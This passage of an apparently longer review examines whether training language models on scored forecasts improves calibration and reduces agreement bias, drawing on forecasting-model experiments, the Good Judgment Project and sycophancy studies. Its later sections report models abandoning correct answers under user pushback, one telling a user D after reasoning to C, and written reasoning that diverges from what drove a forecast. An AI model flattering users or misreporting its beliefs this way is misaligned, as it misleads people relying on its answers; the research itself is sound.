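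Chandak and colleagues trained the final model, OpenForecaster-8B, by using GRPO without the division on Qwen3-8B. The training data was the full set plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They tested the model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from five outlets that had supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster-8B had a better combined score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 15 times as many parameters, although several larger models named the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better. The researchers chose comparison models whose knowledge ended before May 2025, so all of them are now well behind the best available.

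The researchers also tested how well skill transfers between formats. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the model's combined score on open-ended questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve performance on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Calibration transferred more broadly, and OpenForecaster-8B was better calibrated than the original model on SimpleQA's obscure facts and on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. This is encouraging for premise 5, but the prompts still asked for a probability. If forecasting skill barely transfers from yes-or-no questions to open-ended ones, a developer shouldn't assume that it transfers to comments on a business plan.

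*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026) also used questions generated from news, but only yes-or-no questions. It trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of them with the log score, also without the division. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave only 0.239, so the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation. Training also reduced calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes would add noise to the reward, but the forecaster could not influence them.

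### Live events and live searches

The most reliable protection against leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. It collects possible events from 72 websites, turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions and keeps 500 of them. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and makes its forecasts. At 8:30 p.m. the next day the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model.

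Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested every day's version of each model on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved across most subjects as training went on.

On average, the live system could not retrieve an outcome the next evening for 35.65% of the questions, because a source was late or an event had been postponed. The researchers discarded these, so eight days of training used perhaps 2,600 questions. If sources report some outcomes faster than others, discarding the late ones biases what the model learns, much like the question about the minister. The system also doesn't block prediction-market websites, so a model could improve its score by learning to look up the odds.

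Training a model to search also addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments, which gave the model a fixed set of articles. A team from the forecasting company Mantic found that supplying research mattered a great deal (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Thinking Machines). *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised the score of Mantic's model by 7 points with research in the prompt and by 3 points without it. However, training could not recover information that was missing from the prompt.

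In an experiment published in October 2026, Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and let it run its own searches. To keep later information out, they blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages and lines with later dates, and had Claude Haiku check each remaining result. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers describe this as beating the frontier at about 5% of the cost.

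A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is effectively a tie. Claude Opus 4.5 was also almost a year old by then, and Anthropic had released stronger models. More importantly, both scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The market scored 0.189. The test was unusually hard because the researchers kept only questions priced between 10% and 90% and hid the price from the models. When the models were given the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, mostly by staying close to it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting environments, also hides market prices, along with outcomes.

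The filters probably removed useful evidence too. In one published log, two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, and the system rejected a Wikipedia article because it mentioned a later date. Strict protection against leaks therefore means that the model practises with worse information than a deployed assistant would have.

Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any of the four commercial models tested. The trained model also made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8, and was less likely to keep repeating a search after the filters had removed the results.

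### Lucky forecasts and slow outcomes

Luck affects the comparison more when the two reports are close together. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest report of 70% scores only 0.01 better on average than a report of 80%. The difference in scores varies so much between questions that a developer would need more than 300 similar questions for the average difference to exceed twice its standard error.

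Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure how much this noise harms training. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model in three ways. He rewarded the first version more the closer it came to the true answer. For the second, he treated the true answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so that 60 became 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. He rewarded the third only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first version answered about 75% correctly, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%, so training on random outcomes was slightly worse than giving no information about the answer.

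But Levy used standard GRPO, which would push a true answer of 60 towards 100 even with unlimited data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of the division. In a note added in October 2026, he says he regrets not removing the division and believes it weakened his results on outcomes. In another of his experiments, models trained on the outcomes of real events came to answer 50% to everything. The division doesn't obviously explain that, since it normally pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

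One way to reduce the noise is to reward the model for matching the market price. Levy did this with 512 Polymarket questions, and his small models came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that prices are better training targets than outcomes when there are few similar events, as with presidential elections, and that outcomes are better when there are many. A model trained only on prices will struggle to do better than the market. Another drawback for this proposal is that a price summarizes what people believe, even if they have put money behind it, so a reward based on prices would teach the model to repeat the crowd's mistakes.

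Noise also affects the reasoning that comes before the forecast. GRPO reinforces all the text in a response that scores above the group's average, including any bad arguments that led to a good forecast by luck. Lee and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer without mostly sound steps. A forecaster can score higher by moving its forecast closer to whichever of 0% or 100% turns out to be right, even if the evidence didn't justify the move.

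The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its forecast. Xu and colleagues note that an agent can write a coherent argument and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. In one log from Afifi and colleagues, the trained model forecast whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. Starting from old articles, it lowered its estimate to 8%, then raised it to 75% after an April 2026 article about negotiations. It finally submitted 20%, noting that the talks were going through intermediaries and that the question required Trump to attend in person. No such meeting took place. The model would have earned the same Brier reward for 20% even if its argument, which seems to show good judgment, had been much worse.

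Lee and colleagues suggest adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, scored by a judge model trained on experts' comparisons. That might help, but it would be an approval signal, and the judge could learn to score arguments highly when they merely sound convincing.

The wait for outcomes limits which kinds of judgment a model can practise. FutureWorld's questions resolve in a day, those in *Future-as-Label* in days or weeks, and those of Afifi and colleagues in 7 to 90 days. The restaurant owner's question takes a year. Using past events avoids the wait, but only events after the model's knowledge cutoff are safe to use. The training questions therefore come from a short period, and many become unusable when the developer moves to a newer base model. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic forecasts during a boom may do badly in a recession. They propose making older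 events usable by asking about comparisons that models remember poorly, such as which of two products sold better, or by inventing news reports in which events turned out differently. It isn't yet clear whether practice on such questions improves forecasts of real events.

### Misleading prompts and reversed questions

These experiments give good evidence that scoring forecasts against real outcomes can improve calibration, and some evidence that it improves discrimination too. Like the RLCR experiments, they provide much less evidence about agreement bias, because the prompts contain no user opinions.

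Levy's work includes something close to a test of deference, because each question came with a news summary written by another model. One question asked whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by July 11, 2025. The summary wrongly stated that attacks on the first day had already settled the answer as "yes". The trained model answered 100%, while the market put the probability at 0.6%. Levy reports that incorrect summaries consistently misled all of his models, even at the end of training. Most of the summaries were probably accurate, so trusting them would usually have improved the models' scores.

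Chandak and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities for related long-term questions were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. They report in the main text that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in their appendix show overall reductions of 15% and 4%. On the check involving opposites, inconsistency rose by 46% and 37%. A hopeful owner might ask whether the restaurant will survive the year, while a worried one might ask whether it will close. The model's answers to those two questions would probably be less consistent after this training than before.

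## What forecasting tournaments show about scored judgment

Organisers of forecasting tournaments scored people's probabilities long before developers used the same scores to train language models. These tournaments might show whether people judge better, and flatter less, when their reward depends on outcomes instead of approval. They provide good evidence that brief training, teamwork and selection improve accuracy. They provide much less evidence about the effect of scoring itself, because organisers scored nearly everyone and left few unscored forecasters for comparison.

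### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored forecasting tournaments. Five university research groups recruited their own forecasters and competed to submit the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year.

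*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Participants gave probabilities in answer to 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before January 1, 2012. Most questions had a yes-or-no answer. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their probabilities until a question closed.

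The researchers told every forecaster to aim for the lowest average Brier score. They used Brier's original scale, which gives yes-or-no questions twice the score of the now-common version, so always answering 50% scores 0.50.

Forecasters who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. Accuracy could instead earn them status, through leaderboards that showed the top 10% in each experimental group. The forecasters were also an unusual group, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in.

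### Training, teams and superforecasters

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, combining three training conditions with three ways of working. Some people had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine a wider range of futures or to reason about probability. The probability course taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. People worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or joined online teams of up to 25. Another 653 people traded on a prediction market.

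The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, according to when people made the forecast.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1: team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
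| Year 1: team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2: alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period of the first year, probability training lowered the score of people working alone by 10%. Teamwork lowered it by about 18%, and the two together lowered it by 25%. Teams without training had little advantage in the first week but a large one in the last, probably because members shared news as it came in. The team effect includes more than conversation, since the researchers also taught team members to criticise each other's forecasts constructively and insist on good evidence.

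The superforecasters were the 60 most accurate people from the first year, five from each experimental group. The researchers put them in five elite teams, which scored about a third lower than ordinary trained teams in the middle period. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that, for two years in a row, top performers did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if their scores had been mostly luck.

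All 60 forecasters joined elite teams, so it is hard to say how much of their lead came from the teams. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. And they probably differed from other forecasters to begin with. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

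Forecasters were overconfident even though they were scored. When they gave a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% shortly before it closed. Their calibration was otherwise good, and it improved with training.

These experiments did not compare scoring with approval. The researchers scored every group and gave each the same goal, the same flat payment and the same kind of leaderboard. They did not reward anyone for pleasing a reader. The differences in the table therefore come from what the researchers added to scoring, not from scoring as an incentive.

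However, scores were essential for finding the superforecasters, and that may be the closer parallel to training a model. Reinforcement learning works more like selecting among a model's responses than like motivating a person with a leaderboard. The tournaments show that past scores on a few dozen questions can identify people with lasting skill. But those people already had the skill or had learned it elsewhere, while a developer hopes that selecting responses will create skill in the model.

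### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can improve in several ways, only some of which are closely related to flattery. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three: less bias, more information and less noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in a forecaster's predictions that tracks the outcome, and noise is the remaining variation.

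In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. The table adds each forecaster's expected Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Information: learns the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Bias: thinks heads come up 60% of the time | 36% | 0.200 |
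| Noise: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.250 |

The second and fourth forecasters give the same answers equally often, so we can distinguish the one who has learned something from the one who has been fooled only by checking the outcomes. In this example, the noise does about five times as much damage as the bias.

To apply the idea to real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal relevant to an event, which happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster has their own reading of that total. Bias is the average difference between the reading and the truth, information is the covariance between them, and noise is what is left:

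noise = variance of the reading − covariance with the truth

The researchers applied this model to the tournament data and found that training, teams and elite teams all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of the training, which they had designed to correct biases. According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, training reduced noise slightly and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also added information in the short term and reduced bias in the long term.

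Combining forecasts improves accuracy further. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average works almost entirely by cancelling noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

Agreement bias could show up in this model as either bias or noise. Suppose an assistant shifts every forecast towards what its user hopes. If most users hope for a yes, the forecasts will be too high on average, which is bias. If half hope for a yes and half for a no, and their hopes are unrelated to the outcome, the shifts will show up as noise. Averaging across many users would then cancel much of it, but averaging seven responses to one user would not, because that user's hopes have influenced all seven.

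The model also can't measure the effect of scoring, because one of its assumptions depends partly on forecasters being scored. To distinguish bias and noise from a forecaster's deliberate corrections, Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters don't know about their own errors. They argue that a proper score makes this assumption more plausible, since anyone trying to score well would remove an error they knew about. The assumption doesn't hold for someone who knowingly exaggerates to please a client.

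### Accountability to an audience

Psychologists have studied flattery more directly by asking people to justify their judgments to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People who had not yet committed to a view tended to shift towards their audience's view if they knew it. They were more likely to think self-critically if they did not know the audience's view and expected the audience to care about accuracy and how they had reasoned.

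Approval training resembles the first situation, especially when the user's opinion is in the prompt, and proper scoring is closer to the second. Someone forecasting an election can't find out in advance which answer will score well, so they have no opinion to copy. The parallel is limited because the people in these experiments cared what others thought of them, while a model may have learned to agree without anything like a wish to be liked. That would fit Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's finding that a private grader made little difference.

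Lerner and Tetlock's review concluded that people generally make better judgments when they are accountable for how they decided than for how things turned out. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang et al., 2017) reports a later experiment within the Good Judgment Project that complicates that conclusion. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Over ten months, accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for reasoning did, and the gap widened. Those accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully with others.

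This experiment is the closest thing to a test of the proposal in people. Accountability for reasoning resembles an approval signal, because someone else judges how well you think. But nobody in the experiment rewarded forecasters for saying what a reader wanted to hear, so it shows only that scoring by outcomes has an advantage over evaluation by fairly disinterested judges. It is reasonable to guess that the advantage would be larger over judges who wanted a particular answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

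### Forecasting and political attitudes

Another test for reduced agreement bias is whether forecasters become less attached to their own side. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes tested this in a 2019 paper. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they contrast a probability with a claim such as that Donald Trump would either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. They expected that turning such claims into probabilities and tracking accuracy would make people's views more flexible.

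*Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned people either to a two-year forecasting tournament on US domestic events or to a control group that did no forecasting. According to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, people who actively took part held less polarised policy preferences than non-forecasters, described their own politics as more moderate, and attributed more moderate views to the other side.

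The result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. The forecasters researched the questions, stated probabilities and received scores, while the control group did none of these, so any of the three could have moderated the forecasters' views. The comparison also concerns forecasters who "actively engaged", and people who keep forecasting for two years may have been more open-minded from the start. Moderate views can also be inaccurate, because the evidence sometimes supports one side, and someone who holds them can still tell a client what the client hopes to hear.

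People who forecast with others may still prefer agreement. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, a student thesis, describes an experiment in which people made forecasts and then saw forecasts and reasons that were either similar to one another or diverse. Those who saw similar ones revised their own forecasts more often, but neither kind of exposure improved accuracy.

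### When only first place pays

The way a tournament awards prizes can also remove the incentive for honest reporting that a proper score provides. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and one prize goes to whoever has the best Brier score on that question, with ties broken by lot. If everyone reports 70%, each has a 10% chance of the prize. But if one of them reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 70%.

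The others can do the same, and the honest forecasts soon disappear. In one stable outcome, seven people report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can improve it by changing their report. Someone who went back to an honest 70% would never win, because another forecaster would always have a perfect score. The average of the ten reports is still 70%, but anyone who relied on a single report would be badly misled.

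Adding more questions weakens the incentive to gamble because luck matters less over a long contest, but a forecaster who is behind near the end still has good reason to do it. The Good Judgment Project's leaderboards created a mild incentive of this kind, though the project paid forecasters a flat amount, so only status was at stake.

The simplest remedy is to pay each forecaster according to their own score. An organiser can also subtract the average score of the other forecasters, which rewards doing better than the group but doesn't change which report is best. If there can be only one prize, Witkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, propose a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With ten forecasters, and a score equal to one minus the squared error, the chance of winning is:

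1/10 + (own score − average score of the other nine) / 10

If the other nine forecasters report 70%, an honest forecaster has a 10% chance of winning, and one who exaggerates to 100% has a 9.1% chance. For a contest with many questions, the organiser holds a lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as the questions are independent. But luck plays a large part, because even a perfect forecaster has at most a 20% chance of winning any one lottery.

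Developers can accidentally recreate the flawed contest by sampling, say, ten forecasts per question and training the model only on the one with the best score. If the event happens, the highest forecast wins, and if it doesn't, the lowest wins. Training never reinforces the forecasts in between, even if the honest one is among them. GRPO without the division by standard deviation avoids this.

### AI forecasters against people

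The best AI systems now forecast ordinary tournament questions about as well as very good human forecasters. In the most recent direct comparison, one of Metaculus's regular contests, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 1, 2026). A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

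In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team was 20 points behind. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put it only 1.25 points behind in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The spring contest had 297 scored questions, so a modest advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected.

The best individual people still have an edge over bots. In the summer contest, professionals took the top four places on the individual leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Selection matters as much for bots as for people. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so combining many weak forecasters did not make up for choosing good ones.

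Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took first and second place in the spring 2026 cup and an AI system took third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company that came third in the spring, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

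Superforecasters are harder to compare with models because the available data are old. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes forecasts from superforecasters. In early 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters and projected parity for November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

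But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were being compared with people who had made their forecasts two years earlier. The objection is sound, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

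### AI forecasters against markets

Market prices remain harder to beat. By design, about half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's 527 forecasters with those prices as of August 11. Among those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. None did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The Forecasting Research Institute's ranking of Cassi above superforecasters on market questions therefore partly measures how well each uses the price.

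*Forecast-Dojo*, published in September 2026, hid the prices. Its researchers gave 12 models dated news articles and had them forecast 230 Polymarket events at several points in each event's life. All 12 did better with research tools than without them, but all 12 were less accurate than the market. The best had a Brier score of 0.546 and the market had 0.498. (Most of these questions had more than two possible answers, so the scores are not comparable with those on yes-or-no questions.)

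The test favoured the market somewhat. Traders could use any source, while the models had only one archive of news. The researchers also preferred dates when the price had moved sharply, just after traders had absorbed new information. Each model worked alone, whereas the systems that lead tournaments usually combine several. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, collects forecasts from a group of models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

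That design makes it hard to attribute AI forecasters' success to training on outcomes. Some leading systems include models trained for forecasting, but research tools, averaging and better general-purpose models also contribute. Xu and colleagues decline to rank systems across different papers, partly because a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers found that many left out important details of how the systems worked. The tournaments show that AI can now supply good probabilities, but they don't measure whether the same systems would give those probabilities to a user hoping for a particular answer.

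AI forecasters are also weaker on some kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November review based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. One exception is progress in AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

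Conditional forecasts matter more for an assistant because people asking for advice usually want to know what will happen if they do something. The restaurant owner may ask whether the business would survive if they took the cheaper site across town. About a year before Alexander's review, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

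Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the owner's question. Restaurants on cheap sites might fail more often because struggling owners choose those sites, not because of the sites themselves. To measure how well AI can separate these two explanations, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

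## Whether scored training makes assistants less agreeable in conversation

Premise 5 assumes that honesty learned on scored questions carries over to ordinary conversation. But a model could give an honest 60% forecast for a restaurant and still tell its owner in chat that the business plan is brilliant. A direct test would compare how often an assistant agrees with mistaken users before and after training on a proper scoring rule. Searches found no 2026 study that did this. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) comes close, but its reward compares answers with other answers instead of with outcomes. The evidence on premise 5 is therefore indirect.

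### A Brier reward and seven other behaviours

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an exploratory study from Anthropic's fellows programme for AI safety research, comes closest to a direct test. It lists seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth and tries to measure each one.

| Behaviour | Measure |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Rating by a model judge |
| Over-optimising for acceptability | Rating by a model judge |
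| Parroting common wisdom | Rating by a model judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's starting belief predicts how its reasoning will change that belief |
| Sycophancy | Whether reasoning gets worse when the user states an opinion |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well a second model can predict one answer from the others |
| Unfalsifiable claims | Whether a response helps a second model predict facts found elsewhere |

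The judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings, but the researchers don't know whether this would hold if they trained a model against the judge. They checked the consistency measure against ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which come from users' votes and so are themselves an approval signal. The measure of unfalsifiable claims did not work.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had a user support, without giving a reason, a false answer that was easier to justify than the true one. The models became less likely to mention considerations on the other side. The companion post *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* explains that this test measures the quality of reasoning. The test does not directly measure how often a model tells mistaken users they are right.

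The researchers then trained a model to forecast events, with the Brier score as the reward. Its forecasts improved more than with supervised fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. The training improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse.

Outside forecasting, the Brier reward reduced over-optimising for acceptability. The study's example is a request to design a sport in which men and women perform equally well. To avoid offence, a model may refuse the request or omit the physical differences that the design has to allow for. Over-optimising for acceptability is related to agreement bias, but a model could learn to discuss such differences frankly and still flatter the person asking. The study's text gives no result for sycophancy after Brier training.

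Other transfer was scarce. When the researchers trained on one measure and tested on another, about half the tests showed no gain or some harm. They name only two clear successes. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasts made the model more consistent. They don't include the improvement in acceptability, so it may be modest.

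One other reward did transfer widely. The model earned it by mentioning the considerations that people had raised about a question, whatever conclusion it reached. The model even began to organise its responses as forecasting reports with probabilities, although it was not trained to do so. But training it with the Brier reward afterwards worked poorly.

The study, which dates from 2025 or later, is weak evidence either way. Its text doesn't identify the trained model or give sample sizes, and the researchers say nobody should treat it as conclusive.

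### Rewarding correct answers

Outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks provides another indirect test. If rewarding a model for being right made it generally less agreeable, sycophancy should fall during this training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in two open models whose developers added such a stage after preference training.

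| Test | OLMo 3 7B, before and after | Tülu 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Five of the six rates rose, although four of the changes were no larger than 1.5 points. The notable exception is OLMo 3's rate of agreement with opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would be neutral.

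These rewards were not proper scores, and a model trained to state probabilities might have turned out differently. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that training a model to be right will by itself make it agree less. The habit of agreeing is also well established before reward training begins. Across three model families and three tests, the version fine-tuned only on demonstrations already scored at least 85% as high as the final model.

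### Separate habits for forecasts and chat

If a developer adds scored forecasts to approval training, the model may learn to be candid when a prompt asks for a probability and agreeable when a user wants to talk. Its total reward is the sum of what it earns on the two kinds of prompt, with no penalty for inconsistency between them. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, it earns the most by giving honest forecasts and pleasing conversational answers.

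Without approval rewards, the model would still keep any tendency to agree that it had learned from demonstrations, unless the scored training happened to change it. Scored training can do this because the same parameters produce both scored answers and conversational replies. OpenForecaster's better calibration on exam questions is an example of scored training affecting another task, although those prompts also asked for a probability.

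Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers on training a model to produce a "confession", a second output rewarded only for honesty. If the model misbehaved in its main response, it can admit this in the confession and still keep the reward for both. The researchers hypothesise that this will make confessions very honest. That would help a developer who reads them, but a user who sees only the main response would get the same flattery as before.

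Asking a model to rate its confidence doesn't seem to make it harder to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) compared models' resistance to persuasion with and without a request to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. With the request, resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and for Qwen 2.5-72B it fell by between 6 and 25 points in every condition. In people, by contrast, repeatedly stating an attitude tends to strengthen it. The paper tested a change of prompt, so its results don't show how models would behave after training with a proper scoring rule.

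Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B in the opposite direction, rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers, and its calibration barely changed. This is a little more evidence that agreeableness and calibration are separate habits, but Sahoo thinks it more likely that the training was too weak to have much effect.

### What forecasters encode but don't state

Even within one response, a model's stated probability, written reasoning and internal state can be inconsistent with one another. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer had trained to forecast, using outcome-based reinforcement learning. They fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each forecast would be correct.

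The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at discrimination, each ranking a correct forecast above a wrong one about 76% of the time. The probe was also trained on recorded outcomes, so much of its advantage may be a correction for overconfidence that anyone could apply to the stated numbers, rather than evidence that the model had better information than its stated confidence reflected.

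The evidence of unstated knowledge is stronger for a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers did not retrain. The probe ranked 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% for stated confidence. The probe's advantage remained when they excluded responses in which a probability appeared partway through the reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflected the evidence it used, by removing one news article at a time from its prompts. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A Brier reward would not penalise this mismatch, because it applies only to the final number.

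Adding a misleading article had a different result. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5%. Training had therefore left the model usually open about its source but not very sceptical of it. A restaurant owner who pastes in a glowing but worthless market report might get a forecast that cites the report and is far too high. The experiment did not include a user who wanted a particular answer, so it did not test whether the model would misreport its forecast to please someone.

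### Giving in without changing belief

Transfer may also fail because a model can give in to a user without changing its belief. In that case, making its beliefs more accurate won't help. Most released assistants gave up even firmly held answers when the user named an alternative, which Yao and colleagues call "compliance."

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. If "Are you sure?" had prompted the models to recheck their answers, we would expect some corrections too.

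Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for the same thing in written reasoning. They gave models a question, then eight rounds of pushback, including expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C on a question about tonsils. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again, concluded that the answer was C, and then told the user it was D.

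On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B eventually gave up 12% of its answers with thinking mode on and 30% with it off. When it first gave in, its reasoning in thinking mode still reached the correct answer in about half of the cases. With thinking mode off, its text supported the correct answer in only 13% of the cases.

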